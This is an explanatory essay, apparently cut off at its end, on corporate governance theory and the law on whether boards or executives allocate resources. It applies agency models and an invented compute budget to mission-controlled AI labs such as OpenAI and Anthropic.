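# Board oversight and executive control of budgets: governance theory and mission-controlled AI labs

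## Who decides what in a company

Corporate governance is the body of law, contract and custom that determines who may make which decisions in a company and who answers for them. Resource allocation, the division of an organisation's money, staff and computing capacity among its activities, is among the largest of those decisions. In most large companies, a board of directors hires the chief executive, approves plans and checks results, while the executives allocate the resources. Economists and lawyers have argued about this arrangement for about a century, mostly with shareholders in mind. It raises a further problem when the people who choose the board want something other than profit, because choosing directors gives them only indirect influence over which teams get resources.

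### Shareholders, directors and officers

Shareholders supply capital by buying stock, which gives them a claim on the company's profits and a vote on who sits on the board. They have no right to instruct an engineer or cancel a purchase. Directors act together as a board to oversee the company, and officers, or executives, run it from day to day. The board picks the chief executive, and the chief executive and other senior managers pick most of the people below them. One person can hold several of these positions, and chief executives often sit on the board that oversees them. Outside directors have no job at the company, and most also count as independent, meaning they have no tie to it that might sway their judgement.

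Business Roundtable's *Principles of Corporate Governance 2016*, a standard American statement of how boards and executives divide their work, describes good directors as "diligent monitors, but not managers, of business operations". It acknowledges that the line between monitoring and managing is not always precise and that the board may become more involved in a crisis. It has directors themselves decide two matters, executive pay and the outside auditor. Business Roundtable is an association of chief executives, so its text is good evidence of how executives think the work should be divided, but weaker evidence of what boards could do if they chose.

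Shareholders formally elect the board, but they usually vote on names that the board has put forward. The economist Gardiner Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, explained how this could let management choose the board. A small shareholder could stay away from the meeting, attend and cast a vote too small to matter, or sign a proxy, a form that passed the vote to a committee appointed by management. Management could therefore in effect name its own successors. Means concluded that control of a company lies with whoever has the actual power to select the board or most of it, regardless of who owns the shares.

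His best example is a 1929 fight at the Standard Oil Company of Indiana. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of the voting stock, asked the chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused and denied Rockefeller the use of the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller wrote to the other stockholders at his own considerable expense and collected 65% of the votes cast, and Stewart left. Even a Rockefeller had to campaign to change who ran the company, and the people in charge still decided how to spend its money.

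Modern boards have, at least formally, taken the choice of director nominees away from the chief executive. Business Roundtable gives the board and a nominating committee final responsibility for that choice, and says that a substantial majority of directors should be independent. Membership still changes slowly. Companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, appointed 374 new independent directors in 2025, or about 0.8 per board (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *2025 U.S. Board Index*). At that rate, a ten-member board would take about twelve years to replace all its members.

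Outside directors also work part-time. Sikora (2025), in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, reports that an independent director's yearly commitment grew from under 250 hours to over 300 in a decade, while the average board stayed at about ten people. The *Director Pulse Survey* by Spencer Stuart, an executive search firm, found 321 hours a year for directors of public companies and 150 for those of private ones, including travel, but only 95 directors supplied those numbers. Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey* (2024) found 242 and 148 hours.

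Porter and Nohria (2018) tracked 27 heads of large companies around the clock for 13 weeks in *How CEOs Manage Time*, the source of the best-known figures on chief executives' hours. The executives worked 62.5 hours a week on average, according to BloombergQuint's *CEOs Have to Go to Lots of Meetings*, and spent more than half of their meeting time with senior people from their own companies. Over a 48-week year, that comes to 3,000 hours. Ten directors who each give 300 hours a year together work about as many hours as the one chief executive they supervise, who also has the help of a finance department.

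### How a budget moves through a year

Suppose an AI lab expects to have 100 units of compute next year. Compute is the computing capacity used to train, study and run AI models. The lab has to divide it among product (serving paying customers), new models (training the next system) and safety research.

In early autumn the head of each activity submits a request: 60 units for product, 55 for new models and 20 for safety research, 135 in total. The requests predictably exceed the supply, since a manager who expects a cut has reason to ask for more than the team needs. The finance staff test the requests against forecasts of revenue and cost. The chief executive then hears the three heads argue and settles on 45 units for product, 40 for new models and 15 for safety research.

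The plan goes to the board in December. Directors see a presentation focused on revenue, spending and the cost of 100 units, perhaps with a page on where the units will go. They ask questions and approve the plan. By then the executives have rejected many other ways to split the units, and the directors have probably seen none of them.

In May, a new product attracts more customers than anyone forecast, and the service slows down. The chief executive moves six units from safety research to product, intending to return them, but has not done so by autumn.

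| Activity | Units requested | Plan shown to the board | In use by autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 60 | 45 | 51 |
| New models | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| Safety research | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 135 | 100 | 100 |

Safety research has lost 40% of its compute, and the lab has kept exactly to the total that its board approved.

The figures are made up, but the procedure is ordinary. According to Business Roundtable, senior management develops the annual budget and presents it to the board, which "reviews" it. Management then carries out the budget, "making adjustments in light of changing conditions", and keeps the board "apprised" of significant changes, though the board may hear about them only after they have happened.

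The same document is firmer on capital allocation, over which the board should have "meaningful input and decisionmaking authority". Its examples are mostly large and lasting commitments, such as mergers, sales of businesses, dividends and share repurchases. On that reading, a lab's directors would expect to vote on building a data centre but not on which team uses it in a given month.

### Three powers over the same 100 units

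The statement that a board "controls the budget" can refer to any of three powers, and a board may hold one without the others.

The first is power over the total. The directors decide whether the lab buys 100 units, or 80, or 120. This sets how much the lab spends and how fast it can grow, but not how the units are divided. A total of 100 could be split 45, 40 and 15, or 60, 39 and 1. Using this power can even harm an activity the directors care about. If they cut the total to 80 out of caution, the executives choose where the 20 units come from, and could take all 15 of safety research's units.

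If the board has power over the split, the directors vote on the three numbers themselves, so the executives cannot start the year with one unit for safety research unless the board agrees. But if the executives may move units later without asking, the split approved in December fixes only the allocation at the start of the year. The 15 units for safety research are then a forecast, and moving six of them elsewhere in May breaks no rule.

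The board can close that gap by controlling transfers, for example by requiring its consent before anyone moves more than two units out of any activity. If the board has only this power, it can protect the executives' initial allocation but can't improve on it. If the executives start the year with 5 units for safety research, the directors can block a cut of more than two units but can't raise the amount above 5.

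An earmark combines the second power with the third. It reserves a stated amount or share of resources for one use, and executives cannot redirect those resources on their own authority. The choice between an amount and a share matters a good deal when the total is growing quickly. Suppose the lab grows from 100 units of compute to 150 in July. If safety research keeps its 15 units, its share falls from 15% to 10%. That still satisfies an earmark of 15 units, but an earmark of 15% would now require 22.5.

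Even a board with all three powers needs someone to tell it how the units were used. Suppose five of the 15 units go to making the product refuse fewer reasonable requests. A product team might have done that work anyway, and whether it counts as safety research is a matter of judgement. People who work for the chief executive make that judgement first and write the usage report.

Directors can influence how a budget is divided without voting on the division, because they can replace the chief executive who proposes it. A chief executive who knows that the board cares about safety research may put 15 units in the plan where another would have put 5, and the minutes would show only a routine approval. A board may therefore have affected the division even if no vote on it was recorded, but any such effect depended on what the chief executive expected the directors to notice and object to.

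### The agency problem

Executives' power to divide the budget matters mainly because they may want different things from the board and its electors, or may not tell them everything. This is the agency problem, the conflict that arises when one party, the agent, decides on behalf of another, the principal, with different aims or better information.

The modern discussion goes back to *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means. Means, who had published much of the statistical groundwork a year earlier, sorted the 200 largest US companies outside finance by who could select the board. He classified 44% of them, with 58% of the group's combined wealth, as controlled by their own management. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, the largest shareholder held about a third of one per cent of the stock. Means admitted that many of his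 classifications were careful guesses, and he had reasonably definite information for only about two-thirds of the companies. But the broad finding that many of the biggest companies had no owner with enough stock to choose the directors does not depend on the exact percentages.

Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) turned this observation into a general theory. It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some authority to decide. If both look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes choose differently from how the principal would have chosen. The resulting agency costs have three parts: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances to the principal (bonding), and the residual loss, which is the harm to the principal from the divergence that remains after both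 have done all the monitoring and bonding worth doing. In the invented lab, monitoring would include the hours directors spend on the usage reports, and bonding might be an outside audit of compute that the chief executive pays for to win their trust. If the principal wanted 15 units of safety research and got 9, the residual loss is the harm done by the missing 6.

A footnote in their paper defines "monitoring" to include attempts to control the agent through "budget restrictions, compensation policies, operating rules", so an earmark counts as monitoring. They also say that the agency problem exists at every level of management, and in universities and other nonprofits as much as in firms. The chief executive is the board's agent but also the principal of the three heads who asked for 135 units, so a board that wins a better split from the chief executive may still lose part of it at lower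 levels of management.

How executives are likely to use their freedom is less settled. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, show that each generation of writers worried about a different misdeed. Berle and Means feared self-dealing, in which insiders divert the company's wealth to themselves, and looked to the law to stop it. Jensen and Meckling wrote about perquisites, the comforts that managers enjoy at investors' expense, and relied more on incentives and markets. By 1986 Jensen's concern was excessive growth. This last concern is the most relevant to resource allocation, since an executive can favour whichever activity makes the organisation bigger without stealing or slacking.

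Historians Lipartito and Morii, in *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History*, object that later economists read their own concerns back into Berle and Means's 1932 book. They argue that Berle and Means cared less about managers short-changing shareholders than about the power of a few insiders over a large part of economic life, and about whom that power should serve. Their reading has some merit, and it fits a company with a mission better than the shareholder version does. Jensen and Meckling's definition still applies to such a company, because it does not restrict what the principal wants. But a principal who wants AI to benefit humanity has no measure comparable to the profits and share price that shareholders can check.

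### Boards chosen for a purpose

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Nonprofit control gives a nonprofit the right to choose a company's directors, as the OpenAI Foundation does for OpenAI's for-profit company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Trust control gives that right to trustees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, holds a special class of stock that lets it elect a majority of the board.

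The method fits one of Means's five types of control, control through a "legal device", which included stock with unusual voting rights. Bankers used such stock to control businesses with little of their own money in them. In the 1920s, the investment bank Dillon, Read controlled Dodge Brothers, a car maker worth $130 million, with voting shares that represented less than $2.25 million. By contrast, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an arrangement meant to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company.

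OpenAI and Anthropic both say they develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and both need investors' money. Anthropic is now publicly traded, and The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects it to ask shareholders for patience while it burns billions of dollars. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trustees can choose directors who put the mission first, but if those directors act as boards usually do, executives will still decide how much compute goes to products, new models and safety research.

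## Why theory expects boards to approve and executives to allocate

Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983) gives the standard explanation for this division of work. Jensen and Meckling had concentrated on an entrepreneur who sells shares to outsiders, and, as Ma and Shleifer recount, Fama and Jensen extended the analysis to large organisations. They set out to explain why most large businesses outside finance are run by managers who own little of them. Such managers lose little when the company wastes money, so competitors run by their owners ought to drive it out of business. Fama and Jensen argue that these companies survive partly because they don't leave an important decision wholly to one person. Some people propose the decision and carry it out, while others approve it and check the results.

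### Four steps in a decision

Fama and Jensen break every decision into four steps, which are easy to find in the budget of the invented AI lab.

| Step | What it involves | In the invented lab |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Producing proposals for the use of resources | Executives turn requests for 135 units of compute into a plan for 100 |
| Ratification | Choosing which proposals go ahead | The board approves the plan in December |
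| Implementation | Carrying out the approved proposals | Executives run the plan and adjust it |
| Monitoring | Measuring how the decision-makers performed and rewarding them | The board reads the usage report and sets the chief executive's pay |

Fama and Jensen group initiating and implementing a decision as "decision management" because the same people usually do both. They group ratifying and monitoring it as "decision control." Their central hypothesis is that if managers do not bear a major share of the financial consequences of their decisions, somebody else will hold decision control. One person can still manage some decisions and control others. A lab's chief executive, for example, manages the overall budget but controls the safety team's choice of experiments. The theory only rules out one person having exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision.

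The six units of compute that the chief executive moved in May are harder to classify. If the transfer was a new decision, the chief executive both proposed and approved it, so the two roles were not separated. If it was part of carrying out the December plan, nothing irregular happened. Fama and Jensen give no rule for how large an adjustment must be to count as a new decision, so their theory is clearer about annual plans than about later changes to them.

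### Why executives make the proposals

Proposals are left to executives because executives have what Fama and Jensen call specific knowledge, meaning detailed information that is hard to pass from one person to another. They call an organisation complex if this knowledge is spread among many people, and noncomplex if one or a few people have it. Size is only a rough guide to complexity. A small research university can be complex because each department knows things that the administrators do not, while a mutual fund with enormous assets can be noncomplex.

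An AI lab looks more like the university. The researcher running an experiment has a sense of whether another week of compute would settle the question, and the head of product knows which customers would leave if the service slowed down. Neither can fit all of that knowledge into a board presentation. Letting them draft the decision takes less effort than teaching the directors enough to draft it themselves.

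The same argument applies to much of decision control. Judging a proposal also takes specific knowledge, so approval happens at every level. Team leaders approve their staff's proposals, heads of activities approve the team leaders', and the chief executive approves the heads'. The board is at the top and receives only the proposals approved below it. Fama and Jensen say that boards always have the power to hire, fire and pay the top managers and to ratify and monitor important decisions. They do not suggest that boards should seek better proposals themselves.

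Fama and Jensen expected the board of a large company to include several of its top managers, because colleagues who work together learn things about one another that their superiors cannot easily see, and the board could draw on this knowledge. They also wanted those managers protected from reprisals by other managers. American boards have since moved towards a large majority of independent directors. That probably makes directors freer to object, but it also removes some of the managers who could have told them about problems.

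### Why somebody else approves

Someone who owns and runs a shop needs no board, because any money wasted is the owner's own. Fama and Jensen call this owner the residual claimant, the person entitled to whatever is left after the business has paid everyone it promised a fixed amount. Small firms often deal with the agency problem by letting only the decision-makers own the business. But the firm then has to choose its managers partly for their wealth, and owners with most of their savings in one business tend to avoid risks that a diversified investor would accept.

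A large company needs more capital than its managers could supply, so it sells shares to many people. Few of them are qualified to judge its decisions, and it isn't worth their while to try. Marks (1998), in a survey of research on ownership and control, imagines a shareholder who owns 0.01% of a company and would therefore receive $1,000 of a $10 million gain from better management. A campaign to replace the directors costs $100,000, which the company refunds only if the campaign succeeds. If the chance of success is one in ten, the shareholder's expected gain is $100 and the expected cost is $90,000. Shareholders therefore leave approval and monitoring to a board.

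Fama and Jensen argue that concern for their reputations gives outside directors a reason to do the job well. Most of these directors have senior jobs elsewhere, and they use a board seat to show that they understand how to control decisions. A public failure would damage their standing. But that incentive is strongest for failures that outsiders notice, such as a collapse in the share price followed by a takeover. A director whose board overlooks a shift of six units of compute risks little damage to their reputation, since hardly anyone outside the lab would hear of it.

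Fama and Jensen support their hypothesis by comparing kinds of organisation, including companies, professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits. They do not measure how organisations perform with and without the separation. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, point out that there are no corporations without boards to use for comparison. They also think that competition weeds out obviously bad arrangements, but concede that the arrangements that survive need not be the best. The survival of the usual division of work is good evidence that it is tolerable, but weaker evidence that a board with more say over the budget would do worse.

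### Organisations without owners

A nonprofit has no shareholders and therefore no residual claimants. Fama and Jensen still expect it to separate decision management from decision control, because donors, like shareholders, face the danger that the people in charge will use the money for themselves. They discuss small performing companies, where the artistic director typically chooses the performers, judges their work, and initiates and carries out the major decisions. The director holds most of the relevant knowledge, so efficiency alone would favour leaving everything to the director. Such companies have boards anyway, which suggests that the need to reassure donors is reason enough to have one.

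The theory can explain why nonprofit boards differ from company boards. Nobody can buy a nonprofit and dismiss its managers, so a board of insiders and their friends would give donors little protection. Consistent with this, Fama and Jensen observe that few insiders vote on nonprofit boards, existing members often choose new ones, and members are generally substantial donors who serve without pay.

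These members may care deeply about the organisation without knowing much about its work. University trustees, for instance, are mostly donors and seldom experts in education or research. According to Fama and Jensen, trustees rely on faculty senates, appointments committees and outside peer review. Universities also appoint deans and presidents for fixed terms, so they are evaluated even if no trustee has noticed a problem. These arrangements are a sensible substitute for expertise, although the university's own staff still produce much of the evidence.

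The Roman Catholic Church is the only exception Fama and Jensen know of among nonprofits that depend on donations. Its clergy control the allocation of resources, and parish councils only advise. Fama and Jensen argue that vows of chastity and obedience, together with training that is of little use in other careers, tie priests' interests to the church's and partly replace a board. They interpret Protestant lay councils, which ratify and monitor how congregations use their resources, as a response to the misuse of donations. This ingenious argument makes the theory difficult to refute, because organisations with boards count as evidence for it and its defenders can explain those without boards by looking for a substitute.

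A mission-controlled company is one whose board is chosen, wholly or mostly, by a body bound to a purpose other than profit. It has shareholders who want a return, like any company, but a buyer who acquires most of the shares does not get to choose most of the directors. Fama and Jensen's reasoning therefore implies that the board should have few insiders, as in a nonprofit, and that it would depend heavily on what the staff report. Their analysis is less helpful on what the directors should look for, because they were mainly concerned with the diversion of donations. Executives who honestly believe that a better product serves the mission more than another safety experiment are not diverting anything, even if the directors disagree with them.

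### Formal and real authority

Fama and Jensen explain who should approve a decision, while *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) examines how much control the approver has. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders may have little control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives may rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. Shareholders, boards and executives could each refuse, but they often know too little to do so sensibly.

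In their model, a principal (here the board) and an agent (here a manager) can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and some are so bad that an uninformed person would rather do nothing than pick at random. Each side decides how much effort to put into investigating. If the board learns what the projects are worth, it chooses the one it likes best. If only the manager learns this, the manager proposes a personal favourite, and the board accepts it because the proposal might suit it too. The manager then has real authority, although the board keeps formal authority.

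Let E be the probability that the board learns which project is best for it, and e the probability that the manager learns which is best for the manager. Score the board's own choice as 1 and the manager's choice as worth a to the board on average. The more closely their aims agree, the nearer a is to 1. The board's expected payoff is then

E + (1 − E)ea.

The first term covers the case where the board is informed and chooses. The second covers the case where only the manager is informed and the manager's proposal goes through. If neither is informed, nothing happens and the payoff is zero. Aghion and Tirole also subtract a term for the board's effort to inform itself, which the figures below leave out.

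Suppose the board learns the answer 10% of the time and the manager 80% of the time. The board's informed choice is worth 1 to the board, the manager's is worth 0.6, and the payoff is 0 if neither learns the answer. The board's expected payoff is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.532. If the directors investigate more and raise their own chance to 20%, the manager expects them to overrule more proposals and has less reason to work on them. If the manager's chance drops to 60% as a result, the board's expected payoff falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.488, even though the board is better informed.

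| | Distant board | Closely involved board |
|---|---|---|
| Board informed (E) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Manager informed (e) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Board's own choice goes ahead | 10% | 20% |
| Manager's choice goes ahead | 72% | 48% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 18% | 32% |
| Board's payoff if a = 0.6 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| Board's payoff if a = 0.2 | 0.244 | 0.296 |

Most of the loss comes from the rise, from 18% to 32%, in cases where nobody finds a good project. If the manager's aims are far from the board's, with a at only 0.2, these missed projects matter less because the board would have gained little from them. Closer involvement then raises the payoff from 0.244 to 0.296. With these numbers, the two policies give the same payoff when a is about 0.42.

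The example also depends on how much the manager's effort falls. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager's reward for investigating is proportional to the chance that the board is uninformed, which here falls from 90% to 80%. If effort fell in the same proportion, e would drop only to about 0.71, and the involved board would get 0.541 even at a = 0.6, slightly more than before. Leaving aside the directors' time, closer involvement backfires only if effort falls below about 0.69. The model shows that a better-informed board can do harm, but not that it usually does, and Aghion and Tirole call the effect ambiguous.

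They also limit the argument to decisions where the hard part is finding the right project. If everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement or cheating on taxes, more checking improves behaviour. In the invented lab, checking whether safety research received its 15 units is much closer to an audit, whereas choosing the experiments that use those units depends on the researchers' initiative. A board might therefore check the allocation strictly without discouraging anyone from thinking of good experiments.

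### When the board's approval becomes a formality

Aghion and Tirole find several conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority without any change in the rules. One is overload, because a superior with many subordinates can investigate each of them less. In their model, the best-designed organisation is always somewhat overloaded, since a superior with spare time cannot credibly promise to leave subordinates alone. Part-time directors have only about 300 hours a year to consider a whole company, so their lack of time already makes such a promise to executives credible.

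Urgency has a similar effect, because a superior investigates briefly or not at all when delay costs money. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the finished annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it. Directors who receive a budget in December for a year that begins in January are in the same position.

Having more directors doesn't necessarily help, because when several people share the benefits of an investigation, each may leave the work to the others. Aghion and Tirole show that this can reduce the total amount of checking, although many monitors can outperform one if investigating gets much harder the more each person does.

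Aghion and Tirole's account of which decisions a principal should keep is less favourable to executives. They expect principals to delegate decisions that matter little to the principal and much to the agent, or on which the principal can trust the agent. In ordinary companies, headquarters tend to keep decisions about long-term investment and leave purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions. In the invented lab, the board would likewise decide on a new data centre, and executives would divide up the compute each month. But the 15 units for safety research, though a small share of compute, can matter a great deal to directors chosen by a mission-bound body. If they do, and the directors doubt that executives share their concern, Aghion and Tirole's criteria favour keeping that decision with the board.

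### What executives tell a strict board

Boards lack information partly because they lack time and expertise, but executives may also withhold it on purpose. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005, published in a journal in 2007) starts from the fact that a board both monitors and advises the chief executive. The board does both better when it is well informed, but it relies on the chief executive for information about the company. Chief executives like advice because they can ignore it, but they dislike monitoring because it can lead to the board choosing the project.

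In the model, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns which group of projects is worth considering and decides whether to tell the directors, who have time to study only one group. In the invented lab, the chief executive might know that the real choice is between two ways of making the next AI model safer. If the directors aren't told, they could spend their afternoon on a question that no longer matters.

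A chief executive who shares the information gets better advice, and any intervention by the board is more intelligent. But an informed board also intervenes more often, and the chief executive then loses the satisfaction and standing of being in charge. More independent directors find it easier to intervene, so this drawback grows with independence. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive tells the board everything if its independence is below a certain threshold, and nothing if it is above.

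For shareholders who understand this, the best board depends on how much the chief executive values control. If the chief executive cares little about it, they can have a fully independent board and a chief executive who still shares information. If the chief executive cares moderately, they do best with a board just friendly enough to keep the information coming. If the chief executive cares very much, the board would have to give up too much independence to get the information, and shareholders may prefer a fully independent board that manages without it. Adams and Ferreira conclude that greater independence is not enough to improve governance unless directors also get better access to information.

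The obvious objection is that a board could order the chief executive to disclose everything and punish any concealment. Adams and Ferreira reply that directors with limited time may not know what information they need, and so cannot specify what the chief executive must disclose. This seems plausible for information about the merits of rival research projects, but much less convincing for a monthly record of who used the compute, because a director could request that in one sentence.

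Adams and Ferreira also suggest separating the board's advisory and supervisory jobs as a solution. Several European countries have a management board and a separate supervisory board. If advisers do not pass on what they hear, the chief executive can speak freely to them, and making the supervisors more independent no longer reduces the flow of advice, though the supervisors may learn less. Adams and Ferreira think an audit committee on an American board can play a similar supervisory role.

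### When insiders should control the board

Board independence is worth having only if outsiders' judgement makes up for what they do not know. Harris and Raviv (2005; final version 2008) model this trade-off in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, using a single number a company must choose, such as the size of an investment. The best number depends partly on something insiders know and partly on something outsiders can learn with effort. Insiders want a number larger than the best one. The company's loss is the square of the error, so missing by four loses sixteen times as much as missing by one.

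Suppose the number is the amount of compute for the lab's product. The executives' private knowledge about customers typically moves the best amount up or down by 4 units, and they would like 3 units more than the best amount. The outside directors have not yet learned anything useful. If the directors choose the number, the loss from their ignorance of customers is 4 squared, or 16. If they let the executives choose, the loss from the executives' bias is 3 squared, or 9. Neither side knows what the directors might have learned, which adds the same loss in both cases, so the directors should delegate. If the executives wanted 5 extra units instead of 3, the loss from bias would be 25, and the directors should choose the number themselves.

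Harris and Raviv give two reasons why it matters who controls the board, even though the controlling party can always delegate. First, control affects whether outsiders study a decision. Insiders in control delegate only to informed outsiders, which can give outsiders a stronger reason to become informed, while outsiders in control can make the decision even if they haven't studied it. Second, the choice to delegate conveys information, because it depends on what the controlling side knows. For example, if informed outsiders let insiders set the amount, that can be a sign that what the outsiders learned points to a large one.

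Harris and Raviv find that insider control is at least as good for shareholders as outsider control when the insiders' information is so valuable that outsiders would always delegate to them anyway. Outsider control is at least as good when the outsiders' information is that valuable, or when neither side's information is that valuable and the insiders' bias outweighs the value of at least one side's information. These conclusions assume that outside directors perfectly represent the owners. A mission-controlled company would need to assume that its directors perfectly represent the mission, which is harder to verify.

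Even an uninformed board may have some influence through its power to refuse. Harris and Raviv describe laboratory experiments by Gillette and co-authors in which informed insiders wanted every project accepted, uninformed outsiders had a veto, and the average project lost money. Outsiders could have settled on vetoing everything, but in the great majority of cases only the profitable projects went ahead. Harris and Raviv suspect that outsiders would have accepted every project if the average one had been profitable. A typical annual budget probably resembles that profitable case. Most of its contents are worth doing, and rejecting it would disrupt the whole company, so the threat of a veto does little to stop executives from dividing the money somewhat badly.

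### How successful chief executives win friendlier boards

In the models above, owners choose the board's members. In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998), the directors and the chief executive negotiate over who will fill vacancies. Adams and colleagues, two of whom built the model, explain that the directors first observe the company's results and revise their opinion of the chief executive. They can then dismiss the chief executive or bargain over salary and new directors. Later the board decides whether to pay for a further assessment, which might lead to dismissal. A more independent board is more likely to pay for it.

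A chief executive who has done well is hard to replace and can ask for something in return for staying. The directors would rather give up some of the board's independence than raise pay. They start with the degree of independence they think is right, so a small departure from it does very little harm, while every extra dollar of salary costs a full dollar. A successful chief executive therefore gradually gets a board that monitors less closely. One who has done badly risks dismissal.

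Adams and colleagues cite some supporting evidence. Boone and co-authors found less independent boards at companies whose chief executives had served longer or held more shares. Baker and Gompers found several patterns that fit the model, but no statistically significant relation between board independence and the chief executive's length of service, and the estimate was in the opposite direction from the model's prediction. These correlations cannot show that bargaining made boards less independent, since companies choose their boards in response to their circumstances.

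One advantage of mission control is that if a trust or nonprofit fills the board seats, the chief executive can't get friendlier directors just by bargaining with the existing ones. But the chief executive still has bargaining power, because it comes from their perceived ability relative to potential successors. A chief executive who is hard to replace could use it to ask for fewer restrictions on the budget instead.

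Limiting which projects a chief executive can choose may prevent mistakes, but it also leaves the board with less evidence about whether it hired the right person. Adams and colleagues discuss a model by Dominguez-Martinez and co-authors in which a board learns about a chief executive's ability from the results of the projects the chief executive chooses. This argument is strongest for a new chief executive and for earmarks that cover much of the budget, and it is a weak objection to reserving 15% of compute.

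### Rival accounts

Management scholars proposed stewardship theory in the early 1990s as an alternative to agency theory. It holds that many managers identify with their organisation and want to do their work well, so they need authority and support more than surveillance, and strict control may weaken their motivation. In the notation above, stewardship theorists expect a to be close to 1. If a is exactly 1, the closer involvement in the worked example would lower the board's payoff from 0.82 to 0.68. The theory is reasonable for a company with a mission, since some executives join because they believe in it. But people who are equally loyal to a mission can disagree about what it requires. An executive may sincerely think that 9 units of safety research are enough while the directors think 15 are necessary.

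The legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge argues, in his theory of director primacy, that the board hires capital, labour and management and is not merely the shareholders' agent. He gives the board the final say because a large organisation needs a central place to settle decisions. Bainbridge still thinks directors should use this power to make shareholders wealthier, but his account of where the power lies could suit a company with another purpose. His theory gives directors the strongest claim to divide the resources themselves. Stewart (2009), in *Bainbridge’s The New Corporate Governance (in Context)*, argues that the theory's importance depends on what boards do. If they remain rubber stamps, he writes, director primacy amounts to managerialism, the older view that professional managers run companies and directors are figureheads.

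Another objection is that agency theory takes the principal's aims for granted. Marks gives the example of a mining company that has found ore. Announcing the discovery now would raise the share price by 10%, but waiting eight months to buy the surrounding land would double it. By then the company will have different shareholders. A faithful agent of today's shareholders would announce at once, and Marks observes that most modern analysts would not want that result. A board whose mission is to benefit humanity has a similar difficulty, because present users and future generations may gain from different uses of the same compute. The board has to state its aims in terms that could apply to a budget before anyone can say whether executives have departed from them.

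### Five predictions for a mission-controlled company

These theories differ on how closely a board should monitor executives, but they support fairly definite expectations about who will allocate resources in a mission-controlled company.

1. The board hires the chief executive, approves plans and checks results, but rarely proposes a division of resources itself. The people with the specific knowledge needed to draft a workable division are employees. Records of directors who regularly drafted or rewrote the split would contradict this prediction. Records of unbroken approval would fit it, but would not prove that the board had no influence, since executives may have dropped proposals that they expected the directors to refuse.

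2. Directors usually see one option. Suppose the lab's finance staff find that it could afford either 45 units for product and 15 for safety research, or 40 and 20, with 40 for new models in both cases. The executives prefer the first split and the directors would have preferred the second. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the side without formal authority chooses which of its findings to pass on, so the executives present only the first. The directors then compare it with having no plan at all, and approve it. Minutes and interviews could show whether real boards see alternatives more often than this.

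3. Mission control changes who picks the directors, not who holds the information. It does solve the problem in Marks's example, because a trust or foundation that can appoint most of the board needs no $100,000 campaign to replace it. It may also produce directors who care more about the mission and are harder for a chief executive to win over. But they still learn about the lab mainly from its executives, and Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that executives may tell them less if they are strict. Mission control alone should therefore affect appointments and major approvals more than the division of resources within the approved total. Nonprofits and foundation-owned companies offer a partial test.

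4. An aim that is hard to measure gives executives more discretion, unless the board makes up for the missing measure by investigating more. Aghion and Tirole's model contains an argument for the opposite view. If a company can measure profit well, it can pay managers for producing it and leave the methods to them, so better measurement increases their real authority. They cite General Electric in the 1980s, where headquarters ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses but involved itself closely in the high-technology ones, whose results were harder to reward. The two views are compatible. Good measurement lets managers choose the means while holding them to the result. With a vague aim such as making AI beneficial, the board has to examine the means, and if part-time directors can't do that, the executives are free to choose the means and also to decide what counts as success.

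5. The pattern shifts if the board has its own information, staff or earmarks. Staff who report to the directors raise the board's chance of being informed without taking the executives' word for everything, though by Aghion and Tirole's argument they may discourage some initiative. An earmark works differently, because it removes one division of resources from the executives' discretion and leaves them the rest. It should be most effective for something that an auditor can count, such as units of compute, and least effective for something that depends on the executives' own labels, such as whether a project is really safety research. If boards with these tools still approved the same divisions as boards without them, the explanation based on information would be in trouble.

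## What the law requires of boards and what it leaves to them

There would be little need for Fama and Jensen's explanation if the law required executives to draft budgets and boards to approve them. Delaware is the best place to check, because most Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, according to *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) explains that Delaware judges test a corporate act twice, following a scheme Adolf Berle set out in 1931. They ask first whether the people who took the act had the power to do so, and then whether they used that power as someone entrusted with other people's interests should. A board that wants to allocate the budget itself should have little trouble with either test.

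### The board's power over the split

Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a company to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, unless the statute or the company's charter says otherwise. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with the state. The directors of the invented AI lab may therefore manage it themselves, down to voting each month on who uses which computers, or leave that work to executives and supervise it, and the statute does not favour either arrangement.

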